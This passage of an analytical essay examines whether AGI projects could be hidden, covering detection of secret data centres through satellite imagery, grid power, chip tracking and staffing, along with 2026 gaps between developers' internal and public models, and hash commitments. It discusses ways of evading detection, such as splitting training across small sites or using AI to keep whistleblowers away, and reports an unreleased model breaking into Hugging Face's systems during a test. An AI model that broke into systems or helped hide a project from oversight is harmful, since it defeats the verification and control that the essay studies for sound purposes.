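But GCHQ didn't stay ahead for long, since an idea that one group can find in secret with few resources is also within reach of others. The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and three others published essentially Cocks's method in 1977. For the next twenty years, the agency was mainly hiding that it had made the discoveries first.

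AI development involves two kinds of secret, ideas and industrial projects. A new training method might fit in one researcher's head, and a company could hide it as GCHQ hid its discovery of public-key cryptography. Training a frontier model with that method takes buildings and suppliers, as building the atomic bomb did. If somebody found a way to build AGI on a few hundred chips, the GCHQ case would be the better guide to whether the project could be hidden.

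A list of famous secrets is a biased sample because it leaves out any that nobody has revealed. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recognises this problem for nuclear weapons but gives reasons to think few programmes have stayed hidden. A state that wants to deter its enemies has to let them know it has the bomb, and a new leader may choose to reveal an old programme. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa did not announce them promptly.

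International nuclear inspectors used to concentrate on sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, in every such case either somebody discovered the programme or the state abandoned it before it had a weapon. That record covers only the programmes we know about.

### Data centres from above

An AI project's most visible trace is its data centres. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, publishes a database of the largest ones, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers go about it:

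1. They find a possible site through news, company statements, social media or satellite images.
2. They look for cooling equipment outside the building, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all of these.
3. They count the cooling units and fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. This tells them roughly how much power the computers use.
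4. They divide the power by what one chip needs. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

Researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at a Google site in Omaha and estimated 210.5 megawatts (MW) of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit document. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its estimates of computing power use are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Some first attempts were much less accurate. The researchers initially estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another.

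Experts can also disagree about which campus is ahead. *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI expected Amazon's site for Anthropic in Indiana to be the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

Paperwork supplies some details that the images miss. American developers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints and the owner's name. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI traced the power supply of a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, to gas turbines that Elon Musk's company xAI had installed across the state border in Mississippi.

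Construction also takes long enough for people to notice. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites in the database. Outsiders can therefore see much of a company's computing capacity before the company can use it. They can also see problems the company hasn't announced. *Anthropic's claims for Claude Mythos raise questions* mentions an analysis of satellite images by the company SynMax suggesting that about 40% of American AI data centre projects may be behind schedule.

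In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing. By December 3, 2026, the estimate had risen to 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the rest is not secret. Epoch AI starts with the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and many sites below 100 MW attract no attention. Still, a laboratory's absence from the database is weak evidence that it has no large data centre.

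Size makes a big difference to what a satellite image can show. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare sites by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common unit for AI computing, would match their capacity:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What the site looks like from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Has chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
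| 10,000 | 10 MW | Has cooling towers or a chiller plant far too large for an ordinary building of its size |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if nobody is trying to hide them. This conclusion rests on a single test of a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They think nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

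A search that finds nothing is good evidence against a secret project that needs a large data centre, but almost no evidence against one that needs only a small site. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some unknown group is running a large secret project, and that a search would find its data centre 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if the search finds nothing, the probability drops to about 2%. If the project needs only a small site, which the search would find 10% of the time, the probability drops only to about 9%.

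### Electricity

A developer can hide a building's contents from a satellite more easily than its electricity use from the power company. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates what somebody would need to train a large model secretly in the United States within two years. The training would take 10^27 arithmetic operations, about fifty times the usual estimate for GPT-4.

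Doing this in one place would take roughly 20,000 H100 chips and a steady 32 MW, as much power as 26,000 homes use. Parshall assumes that the load would stand out unless the site's legitimate owner was already using at least five times as much. Only around fifty industrial sites in the country, such as refineries and steel mills, use that much power, and regulators and industry analysts already know them well.

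A developer could instead spread the training over hundreds of small sites, though this would take some extra computing. Even a site with 16 chips would use about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as twenty households. Few buildings use power that steadily. In a sample of 796 buildings that used more than 50 kilowatts on average, only six had a typical monthly average above 90% of their peak.

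Power companies have found smaller loads than this. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose use averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that they were taking it from about 4,000 sites at the peak. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by over 80% by comparing the power it sent down each line with what the meters on that line recorded.

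Small sites that share an electricity meter with a bigger user are much harder to find. Parshall proposes inspecting possible hosts in person. In many scenarios this would take about as many visits as American workplace safety inspectors make, around 30,000 a year. A government enforcing a treaty could do that, but journalists and investors couldn't, and they can't see the power company's records either.

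Parshall leaves off-grid power for later work, but a state might well use it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the power draw of 100,000 H100s as about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts. A navy could therefore run a very large AI project without buying electricity.

### Chips

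Chips should be easy to count, because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the rest, and other owners, some of them unknown, hold 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to identify most of these other owners, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, and probably well above the true size, since the missing chips almost certainly have many owners.

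Smuggling can hide chips from view. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many got there anyway. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that smugglers allegedly diverted or that went missing by the end of 2025. In one case, a cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites.

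To estimate a total from known cases, the researchers had to guess what share of smuggling comes to light. Their central guess was 25%, with a range from 10% to 80%. They made a separate estimate from the number of sellers in China and how much each one sells. Combining the two gave a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing.

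Estimates of the Chinese total are uncertain too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent studies that both estimated about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but considers it very unlikely that the figure is accurate to much better than a factor of ten. In the demand-based study, ChinaTalk notes that military AI leaves essentially no public trace.

Buyers of restricted chips do not always hide their plans. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, drawing on Bloomberg reporting, describes developers who named the chips in permit documents filed with Chinese authorities. The developers had little reason to hide these plans from their own government, and foreign journalists read the documents.

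Governments could do better than outside researchers if they worked together. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, has proposed a deal called Plan A, in which the United States and China would slow AI development and jointly track chips. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, partly from chip companies' customer records. In a passage that a commenter quotes under *Additional research for Plan A*, the group estimates that if China began a competent effort to divert chips a year before the deal, it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without the United States finding clear evidence. That range is an 80% interval, and the group acknowledges substantial uncertainty.

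A secret project with 0.1% of 20.2 million chips would have about 20,000, which is what Parshall's two-year training run would need. With 1.4%, it would have about 280,000. The open projects together would still have about 70 times as much computing, so whether the secret project could build AGI depends on how much computing AGI takes.

### Hiring, departures and suppliers

Staff changes can also reveal a project. A new project has to recruit researchers, and their former colleagues will notice that they have moved. A company that automates its research may no longer need some of its staff. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* suggests that such a company could move researchers to other teams to avoid a suspicious wave of departures. If it did fire them, it could say that it wanted a smaller and more talented workforce, as Elon Musk did at Twitter. Departures alone are weak evidence,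 since AI companies also lose and dismiss people for ordinary reasons.

It would be more telling if specialists in one subject left several universities at about the same time and stopped publishing, as the fission physicists did. Hardly anyone has worked out how to look for this systematically. Of the eight sets of proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include tracking where researchers work.

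Staff can also reveal a project directly, either as spies or whistleblowers or by accident. In 2026, for example, a leak exposed Anthropic's Claude Mythos before the company announced it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates this kind of human intelligence as highly feasible and estimates that governments could have it ready in less than a year.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the companies that sell them could also help to reveal a hidden site. A builder, a power company and a cooling firm may each know only part of the project, but a government that can demand their records could combine what they know. The paper also predicts that inspectors would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise hidden by people with good security.

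### What the chips are doing

All of these traces show computing capacity, which is only loosely related to what a laboratory has achieved. A company with 100,000 chips might be training a new model, serving customers, or running thousands of AI researchers on a secret project. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that data centres serving weak models look very similar to those running powerful internal systems. A frontier developer therefore doesn't need to hide its buildings to keep a powerful system secret.

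According to the post, outsiders might be able to work out that a company has more computing capacity than its customers can be using, but this would be very hard because they would have to know how heavily people use the public models and how much computing each answer takes. Suppose they estimate the company's capacity at 1,000 MW, accurate to within a factor of 1.4, and its customers' share at 500 MW, accurate to within a factor of two. The capacity could then be anywhere from about 700 to 1,400 MW, and the customers could be using anywhere from 250 to 1,000 MW. The company could therefore have anywhere from nothing to about 1,150 MW left for its own research.

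Outside observers often don't know which company is using a data centre's computing capacity. AI companies rent much of their computing from firms such as Oracle and Amazon, and Epoch AI says that the arrangements for a given site are often secret. A laboratory with no data centre of its own may still have the use of many chips.

A power meter at the site could show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. In training, the chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering questions produces a much less regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector for this rhythm. Using a meter that takes at least two readings a second, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate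 of 1%.

The training detector was tested on simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also set it off. It's unclear how much it would help with a secret AGI. Every frontier developer trains models, so we learn almost nothing from finding that one of them is doing so. An AI runs an already trained model both when it does research and when it answers a customer, so a detector that separates training from everything else would group these two activities together, although they are the ones an outsider would most want to tell apart.

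A laboratory's computing capacity is better evidence that it hasn't built AGI than that it has. If AGI needs about 50,000 chips, and investors can establish that a laboratory has never owned or rented more than 2,000, they can be fairly sure that it hasn't built it. But this conclusion depends on how many chips AGI needs, which nobody knows.

### Who would find it hardest to hide

A project would probably be hardest to hide for a group that starts from nothing and needs hundreds of thousands of chips. The group would have to build or rent large sites, buy from suppliers who talk to one another, and hire people whose absence others would notice, all without a good explanation. A government could keep some of such a project from the public, as the United States did in the 1940s, but probably not from a determined foreign intelligence service.

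An established frontier developer, by contrast, only has to hide what its newest model can do, because its data centres are already public knowledge and expected to grow. The only people who know could be those who have used the model. So although the impossibility of hiding a giant data centre is a good argument against an unknown AGI project, it is a poor argument against an unknown AGI at a company we already watch.

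AI itself may make a large project easier to hide. It could reduce the number of people who have to know about the project, and *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* adds that a company could use AI to monitor its employees' computers and keep likely whistleblowers away from sensitive work. Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that a given capability needs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this, along with better chips and training across scattered sites, to bring dangerous projects closer to sizes that are hard to detect.

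AI also helps people look for hidden projects. Epoch AI already uses it to find and search permit documents, which is part of how a small institute can follow construction around the world. We don't know whether AI will be more useful for hiding projects or for finding them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* describes simulations in which AI speeds up the technologies that help states build weapons, while detection improves only in occasional steps. Uncertainty about whether anyone would detect a secret programme then grows. That result depends largely on the assumption about which technology improves faster, and nobody has good evidence on that yet for AI projects.

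## How far internal models have run ahead of public ones

An established developer can hide a new system in data centres that are already publicly known. How long it would do so depends partly on its past release habits, and by December 2026 there is a record of these to check. The *internal-public gap* is the difference between a developer's best internal model and its best released one. We can measure it in capability or in time, from the day staff get a model to the day the public does.

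Almost all the usable dates come from 2026 and from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's gold-medal mathematics model, from 2025, is an example of a delay in release. It is harder to measure how long a model exists before anyone outside the company hears of it.

### Claude Mythos

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Because the company had seen signs during training that the model would be unusually capable, it first spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. It had never done this before a wide internal launch. Outsiders learned the date only later, from Anthropic's system card for the model (a document on its abilities and risks).

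The public first heard of Claude Mythos because of a mistake, which *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described on March 26. Anthropic prepared its blog posts in a system that makes uploaded files public unless the user changes a setting. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the system's file store, which held close to 3,000 unpublished files. One was a draft announcement describing Mythos as "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". When Fortune asked about it, Anthropic closed the store, blamed "human error" and confirmed that the model existed.

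According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training Mythos, which scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best public model, on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Mythos was expensive to run and not ready for general release. Selected customers were already testing it, but Anthropic had told the public nothing about it before the leak. Another file described a private retreat in the English countryside where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude capabilities.

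The leaked draft already had headings and a publication date, so the leak doesn't prove that Anthropic was hiding a breakthrough. On April 7, twelve days after the leak, the company published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of the risks from Mythos. The leak probably brought the news forward by a couple of weeks at most. It is better evidence for the more modest claim that a company can let its staff and some of its customers use a much stronger model for weeks without the public noticing.

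Anthropic didn't put Mythos Preview on general sale. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, because the model could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company said its safety policy didn't require this restriction.

By June 12, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. Anthropic described them in their joint system card as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted. So at most 108 days after Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, the public could use a model of the same class for most purposes, though not for the one that had worried Anthropic most.

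The gap is harder to define when two products share an underlying model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 users had the same one, but only one of them could use it to attack a web browser. An outsider who judged Anthropic's abilities by its public product would have been about right on ordinary programming and badly wrong on hacking.

### Model 2

Anthropic disclosed its next unreleased model deliberately. On August 14, 2026, it published a Risk Report, one of a series assessing the dangers of its own models. The report includes two models that Anthropic called Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't expect to use it widely even inside the company. Model 2 was better than anything Anthropic had released.

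Anthropic staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data for other models and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company had no plans to release it.

How much better was it? Anthropic called it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, but a smaller jump than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, picked out scores from two measures:

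| Measure | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of how well the model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers | 54.8% | 50.3% | 62.8% |
| General capability index (AECI) | – | – | 1.5 points ahead |

By thezvi's estimate, 1.5 points on the index is only about a month of progress, while the rise on the researcher test looks large. The index score may be too low because Anthropic didn't need to give an internal model a full set of general skills. But the researcher test is also hard to interpret, since Mythos 5 did worse on it than the older Mythos Preview.

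thezvi presumed that Model 2 was several releases ahead for internal purposes. That seems too strong, because Anthropic brought up the jump to Mythos Preview in order to say that this one was smaller. Anthropic was itself less sure than before about what its models could do, as its most concrete tests no longer picked up improvements.

Anthropic gave a fairly mundane explanation for keeping the model internal. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, it said that it routinely trains "many different exploratory versions of models that we don't intend to release", and that Model 2 was one of them. This may well be true, although an exploratory version that staff use heavily has become a working tool. thezvi suggested other good reasons: Anthropic might have specialised the model for its own tasks, thought it too dangerous to release, or worried that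 releasing it would speed up rivals.

Outsiders can't tell why Anthropic kept Model 2 internal, but the reason affects how far internal models are likely to run ahead of public ones. If Model 2 was one experiment among many, the gap should stay fairly small. If Anthropic kept it because it was more valuable as a research tool than as a product, which would fit the economic argument for secrecy, the gap should grow as models get better at research.

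The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that the report covered the period up to July 15, so its information was already 30 days old when it was published. If Anthropic had started using a still better model on July 16, it could have left that model out without breaking the report's own rules.

Something similar had happened earlier in the year. Anthropic also issued a Risk Report in February, the month staff got Mythos Preview, and the most capable model it discussed was Opus 4.6. A reader who believed the whole report could still have underestimated Anthropic's best model by the largest jump in the company's recent history. If such a report mentions no stronger model, that is good evidence that none existed at the cut-off date, but much weaker evidence that none exists when you read it.

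### Astra

OpenAI disclosed a powerful model before the company was ready to sell it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model is critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

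OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, a step it also described to Axios in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The pause is unusual in this record because it limited what OpenAI's own staff could do.

Another cause of the delay was an incident earlier in the summer, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then stopped some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, although Astra had played no part in the attack. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that it had held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and had restarted the main one on August 28.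 By then it had decided that Astra did meet the critical threshold.

The release began 27 days after the first announcement, on September 3. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, quotes OpenAI's plan to start with a limited set of organisations and add all paying ChatGPT users over the following days. OpenAI kept tighter limits on the most advanced cybersecurity features.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described Astra as meaningfully approximating AGI. Whether or not that description is accurate, OpenAI believed it had a system close to AGI and dangerous enough to need new safeguards, and it told the public about the danger within a day of recognising it. This is quite consistent with the commercial case for visibility and less so with the case for secrecy. However, Kokotajlo expects leaders to hide a system that can automate their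 own research, and OpenAI may not have thought of Astra in that way.

### Delays that the government asked for

OpenAI chose to slow Astra, but it had less freedom with an earlier model, GPT-5.6. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked OpenAI to give the model only to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

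OpenAI complied and started a limited preview the next day. It complained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process keeps the best tools from the people who need them and shouldn't become the default. OpenAI launched to everyone on July 9. If it would otherwise have done so on June 26, the request delayed the launch by 13 days.

In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official disputed that the White House had any say in the matter, insisting that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies" and that testing with government experts is voluntary. President Trump's June 2 executive order does bar compulsory licensing of new models. But a company that sells to the government and fears export controls may still find a voluntary request hard to refuse, particularly two weeks after a competitor lost its best product.

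That competitor was Anthropic, which had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the Commerce Department's order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disagreed with the order and called it a misunderstanding. It thought officials had seen a way around the model's safeguards that exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 around the end of June.

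In April, the White House had also opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives the White House's reasons as security and a shortage of computing power.

So a model may be missing from the market even though its developer wanted to sell it, and the delay may be a sign that the model is strong rather than disappointing. A source told Axios that the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because of its "Mythos-like" capability, which means officials were delaying models because they were strong. An outsider who hears of a government request to delay a model should raise their estimate of it.

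Outsiders may not hear about it if officials quietly ask a company to hold back an unannounced model. Millions of people noticed when Fable 5 disappeared because they had been using it, but an unannounced model has no public users to complain. The GPT-5.6 request became public within a day because Sam Altman wrote to employees about the limited launch and The Information, a technology news site, obtained the memo. A company with fewer staff or a more discreet chief executive might have kept the request secret.

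### The dates side by side

The table lists the four models with the best-documented dates, all from 2026. "Limited access" means access for selected customers or partners. Governments and safety testers often saw a model sooner.

| Model | First known internal use | Public disclosure | Limited access | General release | Known lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24 | March 26, by a leak | By March 26 | None | 30 days from internal use to disclosure |
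| GPT-5.6 | Some weeks before June 26 | By June 25 | June 26 | July 9 | About 14 days from disclosure to general release |
| Model 2 | By July 15 | August 14 | None known | None planned | At least 30 days from internal use to disclosure |
| GPT-6 Astra | By early August | By August 7 | September 3 | Began in the days after September 3 | About 27 days from disclosure to limited access |

The first column matters most for judging silence, but it is the least precise. Only Mythos Preview has an exact date, and that is the day the model became widely available inside Anthropic. The people who trained it had seen its strength earlier. For GPT-5.6, we know only that OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses before the preview. For Model 2, July 15 is just the last day the Risk Report covered, and staff may have had the model for much longer.

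Subject to that caution, both of Anthropic's known lags are around a month, shorter than the three to nine months that Kokotajlo guessed in 2025. Model 2's lag could easily fall within his range if staff first used the model in the spring. One complete lag and one minimum are too little evidence to show that he was wrong.

On at least 60 of the 171 days from February 24 to August 14, or 35%, Anthropic's staff had a better model than any the company had announced. An outsider who assumed that Anthropic had disclosed its best model would therefore have been wrong at least a third of the time.

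The gap in capability is harder to summarize. Mythos Preview was a big jump, and about three and a half months later the public had a restricted version of a comparable model. Model 2 was a smaller jump. In 2026 up to August, internal models seem to have been at most a few months of progress ahead of public ones, except in cybersecurity, where developers withheld the capability even from people who could use the rest of the model.

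### The Axios report of November 2026

More than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills (2026) that both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. Axios published her article, *Scoop*, on November 24.

According to the sources, some people wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal deployment only, while others questioned whether the companies should train new models at all. Some employees feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

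Neither company denied having such models. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and added that Anthropic might hold models back even to its own disadvantage.

Both companies very likely had much better models in November 2026 than they were selling. Mills had more than two dozen sources and could also point to public signs, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude.

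It is unclear how much better the models are. Mills doesn't name them or give test scores or the dates when the companies finished them. Mills also doesn't say how many of the sources had used the models, or how many came from each company. "Far more powerful" might mean a jump like the one to Mythos Preview, which public models had largely matched by the summer, or an unprecedented one. In August, Anthropic had described its best internal model as a noticeable improvement. Either the gap grew a good deal in the next few months, or people who were worried about these models described them more dramatically than the company had.

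The article also does not suggest that either company had secretly gone far beyond human ability. Mills writes that internal models had yet to far surpass human intellect in virtually every field. That is a higher standard than AGI as defined here, which only requires matching skilled humans, so the sources leave open whether someone at one of these companies would have said it already had AGI.

The debate over whether to release future models may matter more than the models themselves for interpreting a developer's silence. Until now, developers have mostly released their best systems after a delay. If Anthropic and OpenAI decide to keep future models for themselves, their past releases will be a poor guide to what they have internally. Mills describes one possible arrangement in which outsiders would get products for business, science and mathematics without general access to the models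 behind them. Outsiders could still see some of what the models can do, but probably not all of it.

### What a missing product is worth

Someone who wants to know whether a developer has a certain capability can look for a product that has it, or for any public mention that it exists. In 2026 these two methods gave different results. Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview and Model 2 but never put either on general sale, so there was still no generally available product long after the models were public knowledge.

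Suppose an outsider gives a frontier developer a 30% chance of having had some new capability for at least three months. Judging loosely by the 2026 record, put the chance that it would still have no public product with that capability at 70%, and the chance that nobody outside would have heard of it at 20%. If the developer doesn't have the capability, assume there is certain to be neither a product nor any credible word of one. Bayes' rule then gives:

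| What the outsider observes | Probability that the developer has the capability |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 30% |
| No public product | 23% |
| No public product and no word of the capability | 8% |

The lack of a product hardly changes the estimate, while complete silence after three months changes it a lot. The inputs are invented and rest on a handful of cases, but this difference would remain under most reasonable changes to them. Silence is much weaker evidence about a newer capability. On March 10, for example, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for two weeks, and the public knew nothing about it.

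The first public news of Mythos came from unpublished web pages, news of the GPT-5.6 restrictions came from a memo to staff, and news of Model 2 came from a long safety document. Someone who followed only product launches would have missed all three, while someone who read the safety documents and the trade press would have been at most a month or two behind on what existed.

This supports a narrower version of the case for visibility than its defenders sometimes give. Large commercial developers do not seem to keep the existence of a much better model secret for long, but they can withhold the model itself, and most details of what it can do, for as long as they like.

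### Models that never came to light

The table of dates includes only systems that have been revealed. A system that a developer finished in 2025 and has hidden ever since is missing from the table, which can make the average lag look shorter than it is.

The problem also affects models that will come out later. A developer might finish two models at the start of every month for a year, disclosing one of each pair after a month and the other after twelve. At the end of the year, outsiders would know about all twelve quick models but only the first of the twelve slow ones. They would calculate an average lag of about 1.8 months, when the true average is 6.5. A table of recent cases favours short lags in the same way, because long ones are less likely to have ended.

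Security incidents provide some direct evidence of models the public hasn't seen. Fortune (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has never publicly named, played a key role in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI has since deactivated it. Outsiders know of this model only because it helped break into another company. Anthropic also attributed one of three cyberattacks during its own tests to an unreleased model. If one unreleased model in ten caused an incident that the public heard about, a single known case would suggest about ten such models, though an estimate based on one case could be far off.

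Most unreleased models were probably unremarkable. Developers train many versions of a model and abandon those that are no better than the others, as Anthropic did with Model 1. A hidden model is a problem for the argument only if it was much more capable than any the public knew about, and companies have more reason to talk about models like that.

Published documents also leave gaps. Anthropic (2025) cut commercially sensitive information from the public version of its pilot risk report, although it showed the full version to METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models. It made similar cuts in its report on Mythos. The cuts aren't sinister, but they mean that a reader of the public version can't conclude from a model's absence that it doesn't exist.

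Looking at older models partly solves this problem, because their secrets have had longer to come out. In the example with two models a month, outsiders who studied only the first month's pair would get the average right. If a developer had built a system in 2023 or 2024 that was years ahead of its time, public models would probably have caught up by now, leaving the developer little to protect and former employees little reason to stay quiet. No account of such a system has come to wide attention, which is fairly good evidence against very long lags in those years.

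This evidence is less reassuring about 2026, because the models of 2023 couldn't do much AI research and their owners had little to gain by keeping them private. Much of Anthropic's staff also knew about Mythos Preview and Model 2 and used both in their daily work, which created many chances for a careless upload, a memo or an incident to reveal them. A developer that restricted a system to a few dozen people would remove most of those chances, and we can't tell from the 2026 record how long its secret would last.

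## How a capability can be proved without releasing the system

A developer that keeps its best model internal may still want investors, customers or a government to believe that the model is good. It needs a demonstration that is hard to produce without the capability but easy to check. For example, most people would need a while to find the two prime numbers whose product is 15,347, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 103 × 149 is right. The gap between finding and checking is vastly larger for numbers with hundreds of digits.

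A good demonstration can convince even a strong sceptic. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that a developer has some capability. Suppose also that a developer with the capability would produce the demonstration half the time, and one without it would do so only one time in a million. By Bayes' rule, seeing the demonstration raises the probability that the developer has the capability to 99.8%. Prothean's white paper had no such effect, because a group with no capability at all could have produced it.

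### Contests and anagrams

Scipione del Ferro, a mathematician in Bologna, found a way to solve equations in which the cube of an unknown number plus a multiple of that number equals a known number. Mathematicians of his time defended their jobs and reputations in public contests, so he kept the method secret, but he told his student Antonio Maria Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher in Venice, and each set the other thirty problems. All of Fior's problems were of the type del Ferro had solved. Tartaglia worked out a method just before the deadline and solved all thirty within about two hours, while Fior made little progress on Tartaglia's problems.

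Anyone could check Tartaglia's answers. For example, 2 is a solution to x³ + 6x = 20 because 8 + 12 = 20. He had shown that he could solve such equations, but he kept his method to himself for another four years. The contest was convincing mainly because a rival had chosen the problems, so Tartaglia couldn't have picked thirty whose answers he already knew.

It also shows a drawback of demonstrations. By his own account, Tartaglia searched for the method because he had heard that Fior already had one. A developer that proves what its model can do encourages its competitors in the same way.

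Some scientists used anagrams to fix the date of a discovery before they were ready to share it. In 1610 Galileo sent colleagues a scrambled string of letters, which he later rearranged into a Latin sentence announcing that the highest planet, Saturn, was triple. Robert Hooke published "ceiiinosssttuv" in 1676 and revealed two years later that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis*, his law that the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force on it.

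An anagram is a weak way to commit to a message, because the same letters can spell more than one sentence. Johannes Kepler rearranged Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a message about two moons of Mars. Galileo had also mistaken Saturn's rings for two companions, so his anagram proved that he had made an observation by a certain date, but not that he had understood it.

### Publishing a hash

Cryptographers have since solved the problem of the ambiguous anagram. A *hash function* is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 gives 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file changes the whole string. A developer can use it to make a *commitment*, a published code that fixes a hidden message now so that others can check it later:

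1. The developer writes the message, such as a mathematical proof or a set of test results.
2. It generates a long random string and joins it to the message.
3. It computes the hash of the two together and publishes the hash somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
4. Months later, it reveals the message and the random string.
5. Anyone can compute the hash again. If it matches the published one, the message is the original.

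To cheat, the developer would have to find two messages with the same hash, which would take about 2^128 attempts by the best known general method, more than any computer can make. The random string keeps the message secret until the developer reveals it. Without the string, a rival who suspected that the message was "We have proved the Riemann hypothesis" could hash that sentence and check for a match.

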